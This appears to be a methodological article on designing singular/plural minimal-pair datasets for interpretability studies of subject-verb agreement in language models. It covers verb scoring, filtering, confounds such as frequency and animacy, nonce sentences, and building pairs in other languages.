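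Whether to count b against the model depends on the research question. If a researcher wants to know how reliably the model produces correct verbs, "have" after a singular subject is an error, whatever its cause. If the researcher wants to find where the model represents number, d matters more, because b is the same in both runs. Arora and colleagues measure an intervention by how far it moves the log ratio between the two expected verbs, so a constant preference for one verb cancels there too.

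Reporting only d can still hide a difference between singular and plural subjects. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) therefore separately computes, for singular and plural subjects, the ratio of the correct form's probability to the incorrect form's. If the two ratios differ consistently, the model is biased towards either singular or plural verb forms.

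### A few chosen verbs or hundreds

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* (2021) argued for testing many verbs, a question interpretability researchers took up later. It distinguishes whether a model can conjugate any verb correctly from whether the verbs it is likely to produce are correct, which earlier tests did not separate.

The paper defines a score for each. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. The model-weighted score is the total probability of the correct forms divided by the total probability of all the forms. For the four probabilities after the singular subject above, the equally weighted score is 1/2 and the model-weighted score is 0.22/0.31 ≈ 0.71.

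The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, show how much the choice matters. "Hand-picked verbs" are those in the original templates.

| Construction | Hand-picked verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subject | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Across an object relative clause | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Inside a reported statement | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

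The scores in the first two columns are based on counts of right and wrong answers, so we can compare them directly. The score falls from the first column to the second in every row. Some of the fall could come from words like "experience" that are also nouns. This explanation is less likely for BERT, which also uses the words after the verb, but its score on reported statements still fell from 0.89 to 0.67.

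A small set of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For "The senators that the skater [blank] are young", the templates test "like", "hate" and "love". BERT got "like" wrong, so it scored 0.67, but the verbs it assigned the highest probabilities were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it conjugated all four correctly.

The errors are concentrated in verbs to which the model assigns low probability. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models also make more agreement errors on verbs that are rare overall, and that models like BERT tend to favor whichever form was more frequent in training.

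Later studies use different scoring methods. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) scored GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences from the 2021 paper's dataset, using the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total for verbs that don't. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) used the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect form, over 6,400 prompts. Hanna and colleagues say that a logit difference or a ratio would also work, as long as it captures the relevant contrast.

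If an intervention halves the probabilities of both "is" and "are", the difference between them halves, but their log ratio stays the same. Someone using the probability difference might conclude that the intervention had weakened the model's preference for the singular or plural verb, when it had only made both verbs less likely.

### Solinsky and Pakhomov's score

Solinsky and Pakhomov used log ratios because three verbs ("be", "have" and "do") would have almost entirely determined a score based on raw probabilities. But a plain average of log ratios gives a verb that the model would almost never produce as much weight as "be". For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" 0.00005. The wrong form is more probable, but both are so improbable that this hardly affects what the model writes.

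Their solution was to weight each verb by

w(v) = −1 / ln [P(singular form) + P(plural form)],

using the probabilities before any intervention. In the example with the singular subject, "be" has a total probability of 0.25 and a weight of 0.72, and "have" has 0.06 and 0.36. A verb with the probabilities of "shoot" and "shoots" would have a weight of 0.11. "Be" is about 2,000 times as probable as "shoot" but has only 6.5 times the weight. If we apply these weights to the two verbs in the example and divide by their total, the average log ratio is 0.70, between the plain mean of 0.35 and the 0.89 from summing.

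Two more penalties apply when a researcher changes an activation. One reduces a verb's contribution if the combined probability of its two forms has gone up or down, since a change of number should only move probability from one form to the other. The other reduces the whole score if the total probability of words that are not verbs has changed. The score for an intervention is then

score = [Σ log ratio × pair penalty × weight] × non-verb penalty,

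where the sum runs over all the verbs. Both penalties equal 1 when nothing has changed.

The penalties lower the scores of interventions that change the verb by disrupting the model generally. But they also combine the log ratio and the side effects into one score, so a low score could mean that an intervention barely affected grammatical number, or that it affected number strongly but also changed much else. Reporting the two measures separately would distinguish these cases. Solinsky and Pakhomov also chose the formula after exploring how various interventions affected the model, so it would be useful to know whether their results hold with a plain mean log ratio.

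Like the 2021 paper, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that models make mistakes on improbable verbs. The 2021 paper treats these mistakes as evidence that models have not learned a general rule, while Solinsky and Pakhomov treat them as noise and give them less weight. Reducing noise makes sense when the goal is to locate a representation of number. But improbable verbs are also a good test of whether that representation is general, because the model is less likely to have memorised which subjects go with them. If a dataset lists common and rare verbs separately, researchers can report results for both.

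### Keeping only the pairs that the model gets right

Before looking inside a model, researchers usually check that it can do the task. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* argues that if the model can't, there is no circuit to find. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) automates this check. Before the search for a circuit begins, it grades the dataset green, yellow or red, based partly on whether the answers are single tokens and whether the model is right often enough.

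Some researchers go further and discard the individual examples that the model gets wrong. Hanna and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, naming a word's category, which was hard for the small version of GPT-2. They kept only the 198 examples on which the correct answers led by at least 0.1 in probability. They report no such filter for agreement.

Filtering out the pairs the model gets wrong makes the mechanism easier to study. If the model already prefers "are" after "The author near the senators", copying in an activation from the plural sentence can't switch its preference from "is" to "are". Such cases lower the average effect and make a real mechanism look weaker. But the filtered results only show how the model works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds or whether the same mechanism operates when it fails.

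Other tasks provide some evidence on the last point. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the full model's answers, including its mistakes. In one setting where about 40% of the model's answers were wrong, the circuit preserved 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. The errors may come from parts of the model outside the circuit, or the model may favor its answer by a smaller margin when it is wrong, so that a small disturbance changes the answer. When the paper compared correct and wrong answers with similar margins on a set of multiple-choice questions, the circuit preserved 46.7% of the correct answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. The margin therefore explains much of the gap, at least on those questions. Keeping only the examples that the model gets right thus tends to select those on which a circuit will look most faithful.

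A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the subject's number, either. Average accuracy on CausalGym's tasks is 62% for the smallest Pythia model and 89% for one with 6.9 billion parameters, where chance is 50%. If the smallest model answered some examples reliably and the rest at random, it would get 24% right reliably and another 38% right by chance, so most of the examples that passed the filter would be correct by chance. Requiring correct answers on both halves of a pair removes some of these, as does requiring a minimum margin.

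Filtering whole pairs also protects the balance of the dataset. Suppose a model is right on 95% of openings where the two nouns match in number and on 60% of those with an attractor. If the researcher filters openings one at a time, the share with an attractor falls from 50% to 39%, and the remaining dataset is easier than the original. In the four-cell design, each counterfactual pair contains one opening of each kind, so discarding whole pairs keeps the share at 50%. The researcher may still have to equalize the numbers of pairs with singular and plural second nouns.

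The choice of verb affects which pairs pass the filter. In the example above, the pair of openings passes when tested with "is/are" and fails with "has/have", although changing the subject has the same effect on both. A filter based on one verb can therefore remove sentences because the model is biased towards one form of that verb. Using the mean log ratio over many verbs reduces this risk, unless the model is biased towards the same number for most of them.

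A study that filters should report how many pairs it started with and how many it kept in each cell, and should repeat the main analysis on the full set. Models fail on different pairs, so filtering separately for each model gives each one a different dataset. A fair comparison requires using only the pairs that all the models get right, and that set shrinks as more models or languages are added.

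## Finding and removing confounds

The researcher still has to check what else differs between the singular and plural sentences after pairing the openings and choosing a way to score the verbs. Pairing controls for whatever is the same in both sentences, but not for anything that always changes with number. In the running example, "author" and "authors" still differ in their ending, their frequency and how many people they refer to.

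### What matching the nouns removes

Suppose that an activation had only two coordinates, one for number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural) and one for animacy (+1 for living things, −1 for objects). Four nouns would then have these activations:

dog = (−1, 1), dogs = (1, 1), car = (−1, −1), cars = (1, −1).

To find a direction for number, researchers commonly subtract the average singular activation from the average plural one. If the only singular noun in the dataset is "dog" and the only plural noun is "cars", the result is

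cars − dog = (1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2).

This direction lies at 45 degrees to the number axis and depends on animacy as much as on number. We can score each noun by multiplying its coordinates by those of the direction and adding the products. The scores separate "dog" (−4) from "cars" (4), but not "car" from "dogs", which both get 0. With all four nouns, the averages are (1, 0) for the plurals and (−1, 0) for the singulars. Their difference is (2, 0), which depends only on number.

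A milder imbalance causes a smaller error. If 80% of the singular nouns and 20% of the plural nouns are animate, the averages are (−1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6), and their difference, (2, −1.2), is still 31 degrees away from the number axis.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of error in real models, using Spanish. Their program takes a natural sentence, changes the gender or number of one noun, and adjusts the articles and adjectives that agree with it. It changes nothing else, even when the result is odd, so "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". Probes that read gender from sentence-level activations scored above 90% on the original data, but around 60%, close to chance, when the dataset also contained the altered sentences. Most of their original accuracy apparently came from what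 men and women tend to do in text. Number is probably less tied to topic than gender, so a number probe might lose less accuracy.

Amini and colleagues also criticise templates because a narrow range of sentences can give a biased estimate of a property's effect, even when every pair is minimal. Template writers can at least vary the kind of noun deliberately. Marvin and Linzen wrote animate and inanimate versions of several agreement templates, such as "the movies that the security guard likes are good", and used every combination of singular and plural for the two nouns.

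Published pairs don't always match vocabulary this carefully. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) lists sets of grammaticality pairs in which the good and bad sentences use different words. In a set about verbs that can drop their object, many good sentences use "buy" or "investigate", while many bad ones use "listen to" or "boast about". In another set, the bad sentences contain common sequences such as "What is", and the good ones have "What" followed by a noun. A model that assigns higher probability to common word sequences would fail that set whether or not it encodes the grammar. These sets test phenomena other than agreement, but anyone who writes singular and plural sentences separately can make the same mistake.

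### A plural feature that responds to people

The calculation with "dog" and "cars" assumed that number and animacy contribute separately. Now add a third coordinate that is 1 for animate plurals and 0 for everything else, so that "dogs" becomes (1, 1, 1) and "dog" becomes (−1, 1, 0). The perfectly matched pair gives

dogs − dog = (2, 0, 1).

The third coordinate is still nonzero because, among animals, it always changes along with number. Adding an equal number of object pairs only shrinks it, making the difference (2, 0, 0.5). To detect the confound, the researcher has to compute the difference separately for animals and objects and compare the results.

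The human-plural feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M resembles this third coordinate. It belongs to the embedding layer, where each token gets its initial vector. Its strongest tokens include "men", "women", "teachers" and "farmers", but also "hospitals", "firms", "cities" and "governments", so "people and organisations" may be a better label. Among the other plural features in the same layer, one was strongest for concrete objects ("lamps", "trucks", "batteries") and another for art, learning and religion ("poems", "scholars", "churches").

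The human-plural feature does affect the verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set this feature to its singular value in plural sentences with a relative clause, the model's verb preference moved 53% of the way to its preference on the corresponding singular sentences. The feature for objects also had an effect of 53%, and the strongest plural feature had an effect of 64%. The effects of the eight features they list for these sentences add up to 360% of the difference between singular and plural, so the features can't contribute independently. Either they overlap, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect, or the model needs several of them at once to choose a plural verb firmly.

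A researcher who used only nouns for human roles, as Yao and colleagues did in their main templates, could therefore find a direction for plural people, see it change the verb, and mistake it for a direction for grammatical number. The problem may be smaller in larger models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same search found fewer number features, and one of them had the largest effect in all three constructions tested.

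### The plural ending, frequency and length

If a noun's singular and plural are each a single token, the model receives two arbitrary token indices, not the letter "s", though it may still have learned something about spelling from its training text. If the tokenizer splits the noun, the ending can be its own token, and a probe at that position could succeed by detecting the "s".

Irregular plurals such as "men", "children" and "mice" break the link between number and the ending. BLiMP has separate sets for them, and models handle them well. *Explain-then-Process* (2025), a study of prompts that explain a grammar rule, reports scores of 100% on both irregular-plural agreement sets and at least 98% on the two regular ones. Correct verbs after "men" show that the model doesn't need the ending to agree, but not that a direction extracted from regular nouns ignores it. For that, the researcher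 has to apply the direction to irregular nouns. English also has nouns that separate the ending from the meaning:

| Noun | Ends in "-s" | Refers to several things | Takes a plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | yes | yes | yes |
| men | no | yes | yes |
| scissors | yes | usually no | yes |
| mathematics | yes | no | no |
| furniture | no | usually yes | no |

A direction for grammatical number should put "scissors" with the plurals, and "mathematics" and "furniture" with the singulars. The argument for using these nouns comes from linguistics, not from experiments with models. They can't form counterfactual pairs, because "scissors" has no singular and "mathematics" has no plural, but they can still test a direction that comes from ordinary pairs. Amini and colleagues had the same problem with the gender of Spanish nouns for objects. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so changing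 its gender would mean changing the word, and they left such nouns out.

Frequency confounds are harder to spot because no single pair looks wrong. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, measured how unusual each token's activation was compared with activations from ordinary text, and found that this correlated with the token's frequency, most strongly in the lower layers. If most plurals in a dataset are rarer than their singulars, a direction found in those layers may partly separate rare words from common ones.

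Let n be the effect of number on some measurement, and k the effect of a given frequency ratio between the two forms. The plural's measurement minus the singular's is n − k in pairs whose plural is rarer by that ratio, and n + k in pairs whose plural is more common by the same ratio. The average of these two differences is n, and half the gap between them is k. Nouns such as "parents" and "shoes" may be more common in the plural, and counts from the model's training data can confirm this.

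The number of tokens is the easiest of the three to control, by choosing nouns whose singular and plural are each a single token. Invented nouns remove both frequency and familiar meaning, but they tend to bring back the problem of token count. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the plurals of 30 made-up words in each of four languages, using the same sentence frame throughout. This is a good test of whether a model can form a plural, but such words would be less suitable as subjects in an agreement dataset because they would usually split into several tokens, and the plural would often end in a token that other plurals share.

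### Changing number without changing the noun

"Sheep" has the same written form in the singular and the plural, a case of syncretism. In "this sheep" and "these sheep", the noun is the same token in the same position, so any difference in its activation must come from the word before it. A probe that decodes number from that activation can't be relying on the noun's spelling, frequency or token count.

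A test that contrasts "this sheep" with "these sheep" could be detecting the word "these" rather than grammatical number. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that builds agreement tests around rare words, describes a related problem. Exchanging a singular noun for a plural one in a test of "this" and "these" can also make a later verb wrong, so the pair no longer tests one rule. Cutting the sentence off before the verb removes this second cue. With "sheep", the word before the noun has to stay, because nothing else marks number. The researcher can instead vary that word, using "this" and "these" in some pairs and "one" and "several" in others, and check that the result carries over. This design also still needs to be validated on models.

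Two singular nouns joined by "and" make a plural subject without a plural noun. For example, replacing "near" with "and" in "The boy near the girl" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". "The boy or the girl", which takes "is" in standard English, can be used to test whether a result depends on having two joined nouns.

*Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models* (2019) tested early neural models in English and French on nouns joined by a conjunction. One experiment used strings like "I fixed the window and the doors", where only "the doors" can be the subject of a following verb. When the second noun was plural, all the models gave a plural verb much higher probability than a singular one. That is correct, but a model that simply matches the verb to the nearest noun would do the same, so a model also needs to pass on phrases like "The boy and the girl", which take a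 plural verb even though the nearest noun is singular.

Each type of minimal pair has a different confound. Regular pairs change the noun's ending, "sheep" pairs change the determiner, and joined nouns change the conjunction. If a direction in the model's activations found using regular pairs also separates singular from plural in the other two sets, none of these three cues can be the whole explanation. Similarly, if the direction separates singular from plural in a language with different plural endings, the English endings can't be the whole explanation.

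### A plural noun, a plural subject or a plural verb

In "The authors", three things become true at once: the opening contains a plural noun, its subject is plural, and a plural verb may come next. An activation that tracked any one of these would separate "The author" from "The authors". Other openings pull them apart:

| Opening | Contains a plural noun | Subject is plural | Plural verb form can come next |
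|---|---|---|---|
| The author | no | no | no |
| The authors | yes | yes | yes |
| The author near the senators | yes | no | no |
| The boy and the girl | no | yes | yes |
| The authors near the | yes | yes | no |
| Can the authors | yes | yes | no |
| I | no | no | yes ("have", "know") |

Where a researcher reads the activation matters as much as the sentence. After "The authors near the", the model has to retain the subject's number, but the next word can't be a verb. An activation that represents a plural subject should be present there, and one that predicts a plural verb as the next word should be absent. "Can the authors" is also useful because the verb that follows has the same form for both numbers ("Can the author be", "Can the authors be"). "I" differs from the other subjects in person as well as number, so it is better as an extra check than as one side of a pair.

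Solinsky and Pakhomov found a case in Pythia-70M where these variables differ. One feature promotes plural verbs, which suggests the label "say a plural verb". But when the main subject was plural, the feature appeared on every word of the relative clause that followed, including words that no verb could follow. This distribution fits the label "the main subject is plural" better. In openings such as "The boys that the mother", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular, but the feature is still active and promotes a plural verb. Removing it from the last word increased the model's preference for singular verbs.

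These are the scores that three simple rules for choosing the verb would get, assuming equal numbers of every combination of singular and plural nouns in the first four rows:

| Construction | Agree with the first noun | Agree with the nearest noun | Plural if any noun is plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The author near the senators | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| The athlete that the manager | 50% | 100% | 75% |
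| The athlete that the manager near the clerks | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| The boy and the girl | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth construction is particularly useful because the subject of the next verb, "manager", is neither the first noun nor the nearest. But such sentences are hard to process, and people may get many of them wrong too, so a model's failure on them is weaker evidence that it doesn't encode number than success is that it does.

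### Sentences without meaning

Even when the nouns within a pair are matched, a model can identify the subject by its meaning. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", for example, it could use the fact that people eat and capitals don't. One solution is to choose nouns whose meanings fit the verb equally well, such as "author" and "senators" with "is". A more drastic solution is to use nonce sentences, which keep the grammar of the original sentences but replace the words with random words of the same category.

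Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, introduced the method for testing language models. They took sentences from grammatically annotated corpora in four languages, with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. They then made nine nonce versions of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, proper name and numeral with a random word that had the same grammatical features. Words like "the" and "with" stayed. For English they excluded words that often belong to more than one category. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They tested LSTMs:

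| Language | Original sentences | Nonce sentences | Nonce, five-word counting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

The last column gives the scores of a model that relies on counts of sequences of up to five words. On the nonce sentences, it does about as well as always choosing the more frequent form, so local word sequences can't explain the LSTMs' scores.

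The English average combines only two constructions, from 41 original sentences. Replacing the words lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause from 89.6% to 68.7%, but raised it on agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction from 67.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose on the second because the originals included ambiguous cases such as "if you have any questions or need", where "need" could be a noun, and the replacements removed much of that ambiguity. The LSTMs therefore depended on vocabulary for English subject-verb agreement much more than the average indicates.

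*Does BERT really agree?* (2022) separated the constructions more systematically. It used nine agreement templates from Marvin and Linzen, with 10,000 nonce sentences for each, half singular and half plural. Any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. BERT lost little accuracy on simple sentences and on verbs inside an object relative clause, but fell close to the 50% expected by chance when a prepositional phrase or relative clause with an attractor came between the subject and the verb. It also had trouble with reported statements such as "The boy knows the girls play", where "the girls" can look like the object of "knows". Adding "that" after "knows" solved the problem.

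A second experiment replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. When an attractor was present, replacing the verb or the words just before it hurt BERT's performance most, while replacing the subject or the attractor had little effect. Words near the verb shouldn't affect agreement, so BERT seems to have relied partly on familiar word sequences.

The near-chance results call for some caution because two of the nine randomly chosen nonce sentences that the paper prints contain agreement errors. For example, the paper gives "The bombings that the tune picks flows" as the correct version, although "bombings" needs "flow". These may be misprints, but if the test data contained many such errors, they would lower the scores for reasons unrelated to BERT.

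### Are nonce sentences a fair test?

The main objection to nonce sentences is that training data contains almost nothing like them. A low score could mean that the model normally relies on word associations, or that strange input has disrupted a mechanism that works well on ordinary text. In Gulordava and colleagues' Italian experiment, people also did worse on nonce sentences. Their accuracy fell from 94.5% on the original sentences to 88.4% on the nonce ones, a drop of 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the LSTMs. Since Italian speakers do have a rule for agreement, a drop of this size is not enough to show that a model lacks one.

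Random replacement can also break the grammar. "It stays the shuttle" gives "stays" an object it can't take, and Gulordava and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a stricter method that replaces a word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the same syntactic context, for example with a direct object. Language-specific rules then fix details such as "a" and "an", and native speakers in the project helped correct these rules. The method covers Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

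Annotators judged 78% of the English sentences from the stricter method grammatical, compared with 36% of those from the older method. The figures were 73% and 10% for German, and 87% and 0% for French. The comparison was small, with 39 English, 153 German and 30 French items and one or two annotators per language. Still, it suggests that some of the accuracy that models lost on the older method's nonce sentences was due to ungrammatical input.

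Arps and colleagues tested probes that reconstruct a sentence's syntactic structure from a model's activations. In English, the probes identified both the governing word and the relation correctly for 67.9% of words in multilingual BERT and 52.2% in mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model. On the stricter sentences, these shares fell by 4.1 and 6.5 points. Across the five languages, the drops were 3 to 8 points for BERT and 6 to 14 for mGPT. Most of the structure the probes could read therefore didn't depend on plausible meanings. These results concern syntax in general, so a probe for number could behave differently.

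Experiments with more recent models support the same conclusion but don't repeat the agreement test. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced every word of its English test sentences with an invented one, then switched off the 1% of neurons that mattered most for English sentences that follow phrase structure. Accuracy also fell on the invented-word versions, and it fell more for those that follow phrase structure than for those with rules based on word position, so the neurons can't have been responding only to English vocabulary. But this doesn't show whether a current model would choose the right verb in a nonce sentence with an attractor. BERT dates from 2018, so the test would need to be repeated on a newer model.

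The sentences are now easy to generate. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the words of a large web corpus within detailed grammatical categories, so that plural nouns replace only plural nouns and agreement is preserved. It describes the output as syntactically well formed, but this is probably overstated, since such categories don't usually record whether a verb takes an object. For agreement pairs, a builder can avoid the problem by using templates without objects, or only verbs that fit every frame.

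Success on nonce sentences is strong evidence that a model doesn't need word associations, but failure can have several explanations. Nonce sentences are therefore more useful as a test set than as the main dataset. A researcher can extract a number direction from ordinary pairs and then check whether it still separates singular from plural subjects in "The gift in the origins" and "The gifts in the origins".

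### A checklist

In the last column, "design" marks tests that follow from English grammar but have no reported results in the studies above.

| What changes along with number | Test that reveals it | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| The nouns' meaning or topic | Use both forms of every noun | Gender probes fell from above 90% to about 60% (Amini and colleagues) |
| Being a plural of one kind, such as people | Build on people, test on objects | Found in Pythia-70M (Solinsky and Pakhomov) |
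| The "-s" ending | Irregular plurals; "mathematics" | Verb choice tested with irregular plurals; "mathematics" is design |
| Referring to several things | "Scissors" and "furniture" | Design |
| Frequency | Add nouns whose plural is more common | Frequency affects lower layers (Li); the reversal is design |
| Number of tokens | Use nouns with single-token forms | Standard practice |
| The noun token itself | "This sheep" and "these sheep"; "the boy and the girl" | Joined nouns tested on early models; "sheep" is design |
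| A plural noun anywhere in the opening | Change only the second noun | Some features follow the wrong noun (Solinsky and Pakhomov) |
| A plural verb coming next | Read the activation at "near the"; use "Can the authors" | Partly tested in Pythia-70M; "Can the authors" is design |
| The number of the first or nearest noun | Put the subject between two other nouns | Design |
| Habitual word combinations | Nonce sentences | LSTMs and BERT, with large drops in some constructions |
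| The identity of particular nouns | Hold out nouns; train a control probe on arbitrary labels | Yao and colleagues' circuit passed with new nouns |

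## Making the same pairs in other languages

A number direction from English pairs could still depend on English endings or on how common English plurals are. Pairs in another language can test for this, but translating the English pairs word for word often fails because languages differ in which words show number. Changing one word in English may mean changing two or three in the translation, and sometimes the verb stays the same.

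| Language | Singular | Plural | What changes before the verb | Does the verb change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The teacher … is | The teachers … are | noun | yes |
| Spanish | El ejecutivo … es | Los ejecutivos … son | article and noun | yes |
| German | Der Lehrer … ist | Die Lehrer … sind | article | yes |
| Swedish | Läraren … är | Lärarna … är | noun | no |
| Chinese | Zhè wèi lǎoshī … shì | Zhèxiē lǎoshī … shì | "this" or "these" | no |

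### Why word-for-word translation fails

In Spanish, the article shows the subject's number before the noun does. If a researcher copies only the noun's activation from the plural run into the singular one, the activation at "El" still comes from the singular run, and later positions can use it. The model may therefore still predict a singular verb, even if it handles number just as it does in English. Copying the activations for the whole subject phrase in both languages makes the comparison fairer.

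In German, "Lehrer" (teacher) has the same form in the singular and plural, as "sheep" does in English. German has many such nouns, so it is a good source of these pairs. But the vector that enters the first layer at "Lehrer" is the same in both runs, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing. Comparing the effect of the subject noun at the first layer across languages would therefore show a large effect in English and none in German, purely because of the spelling.

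The German article "die" is also a confound, because it goes with feminine singular nouns as well as plurals. "Die Lehrer" takes "sind", but "die Lehrerin" (the female teacher) takes "ist". Adding feminine singular subjects shows whether a direction follows the subject's number or just the word "die".

Longer constructions cause more trouble. "The guard that liked the doctor" and "The guards that liked the doctor" differ in one word, but the equivalents in Spanish and German differ in three:

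- El guardia que odiaba al médico / Los guardias que odiaban al médico
- Der Lehrer, der den Arzt mochte / Die Lehrer, die den Arzt mochten

When the subject of a sentence with a relative clause goes from singular to plural, the article, noun and embedded verb change in Spanish, and the article, relative pronoun and embedded verb change in German. A model could then copy the number of the embedded verb. In English, the past tense prevents this. Prepositional phrases are safer, but a translator may find "El guardia cerca de los médicos" (the guard near the doctors) stiff and write "que está cerca" (who is near), which brings back an agreeing verb.

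Sometimes the translation has no verb to predict. Russian and Hebrew normally leave out "be" in the present tense, so the researcher has to replace "is" and "are" with another verb or use another tense.

Translation can also change how misleading an attractor is. In German, "near the senators" becomes "neben den Senatoren", where "den" shows that the noun is not the subject. English has no such marking on "the senators", so the German sentence may be easier even though it has the same structure and attractor.

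### Missing subjects and verbs that show gender

Speakers of Spanish, Italian, Polish and Turkish usually leave out subject pronouns. In Spanish, "hablan" alone means "they speak", so an English opening that consists only of "They" may translate to nothing. Noun subjects avoid this problem in most constructions, but not all. In "Los autores que", the relative clause can have an unexpressed singular subject, so both "conocen" (the authors who know) and "conoce" (the authors whom he or she knows) are correct as the next word.

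In some languages the verb also agrees in gender. The Russian for "wrote" is "pisal" after a masculine singular subject, "pisala" after a feminine one and "pisalo" after a neuter one, but "pisali" after any plural. The two subjects in a pair should therefore be forms of the same noun, and the singular answer should match that noun's gender. The dataset needs nouns of all genders, because a set with only masculine nouns would yield a direction from masculine singular to plural, which may differ from a direction for number.

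Agreement can also depend on meaning and word order. Jumelet and colleagues note that an Arabic verb takes the plural form only when it follows a plural human subject. Translating English templates with subjects like "the movies" would therefore label the wrong verb form as correct.

### Languages whose verbs do not agree

Two openings that call for the same verb can't form a counterfactual pair for agreement, but they can serve as a control. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) compares Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese with 24 languages whose verbs agree.

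Swedish helps separate a plural subject from an upcoming plural verb, as "Can the authors" does in English. "Lärarna" (the teachers) is plural, but no plural verb form can follow it. In Chinese the noun doesn't change, so the Chinese for "this teacher" and "these teachers" works like the English pairs with "sheep".

The usual score doesn't work for these languages, because the difference between the logits of two verb forms is always zero when the forms are the same word. Gidi and colleagues therefore used a second measure: how much copying an activation raises the logit of the one expected form. This is harder to interpret, because the logit might rise if the model predicts that verb more strongly after "he" than after "I", which may have nothing to do with agreement.

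Swedish verbs don't agree with the subject in number, but adjectives and participles do, as in "Läraren är trött" (the teacher is tired) and "Lärarna är trötta" (the teachers are tired). Tracking the subject's number would therefore still help a model predict Swedish text, so finding number in its activations would not be surprising. MultiBLiMP contains 201 Swedish pairs, presumably with participles.

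English also has pairs that can serve as controls because the verb form stays the same, such as "The author wrote" and "The authors wrote", or "I speak" and "you speak". Comparing these with ordinary agreement pairs isolates the effect of agreement better than comparing English with Swedish, because the language and tokenizer do not change.

### Four routes

Some researchers have made multilingual pairs by translating English templates, as Mueller and colleagues did for the 2020 benchmark *CLAMS* and Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). Others have written new pairs in the target language, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024). Researchers have also filled a fixed frame with verbs from inflection tables and altered sentences from treebanks (collections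 of text with grammatical annotations).

| Route | Examples | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate templates | CLAMS; Brinkmann and colleagues | Meaning and construction match the English set | Constructions with no equivalent; one-word changes |
| Write new pairs | Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Words suit the language and its tokens | Item-by-item match with English |
| Fill one frame | Gidi and colleagues | Word order, position and final token | Noun subjects, attractors and ordinary sentences |
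| Alter treebank sentences | MultiBLiMP; Amini and colleagues | Sentences are natural and varied | Equal length, construction and vocabulary across languages |

Jumelet and colleagues report that native speakers translated Marvin and Linzen's sentences "where applicable" for CLAMS, which covers five languages, including German, Hebrew and Russian. Some English constructions have no equivalent. For example, English allows "the author the guards like", but German needs a relative pronoun, which shows the number of "author". CLAMS consists of grammaticality pairs, but Marvin and Linzen's templates contain singular and plural versions of each subject, so a researcher can regroup many of the sentences into counterfactual pairs.

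Brinkmann and colleagues adapted and translated CausalGym's pairs, which already have the counterfactual form. Their French example is "Le docteur" and "Les docteurs", followed by "est" and "sont". In their German example, "Der Schauspieler" and "Die Schauspieler" (the actor, the actors), only the article changes. Their English example uses the verbs "discovers" and "discover", so the printed examples are equivalent in structure but are not translations of one another, and a difference in results between languages could come partly from the verb.

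Their Turkish example is more doubtful. The openings mean "The nurse … sure of the next steps" and "The nurses … sure of the next steps", and the expected continuations are "değil" and "değiller", the singular and plural of "is not". But the plural ending on a Turkish verb is optional. In the Turkish treebanks that Jumelet and colleagues counted, plural subjects before the verb had a singular verb 83.9% of the time. The count covers ordinary verbs rather than "değil", but the plural ending is optional on "değil" too, so "değil" is probably correct after both openings. This matters less for Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, which was about changing the model's translations of the sentences, than it would for a test of which verb the model predicts.

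Ferrando and Costa-jussà took their English pairs from CausalGym's set with subject relative clauses. For Spanish, they asked GPT-4 for nouns and verbs, removed every word that took more than one token, and built sentences like the English ones. The models had to predict present and past forms of "be" and "have". They chose the Gemma models partly because their 256,000-token vocabulary contains many whole non-English words. With a smaller vocabulary, the same filter might leave too few Spanish nouns.

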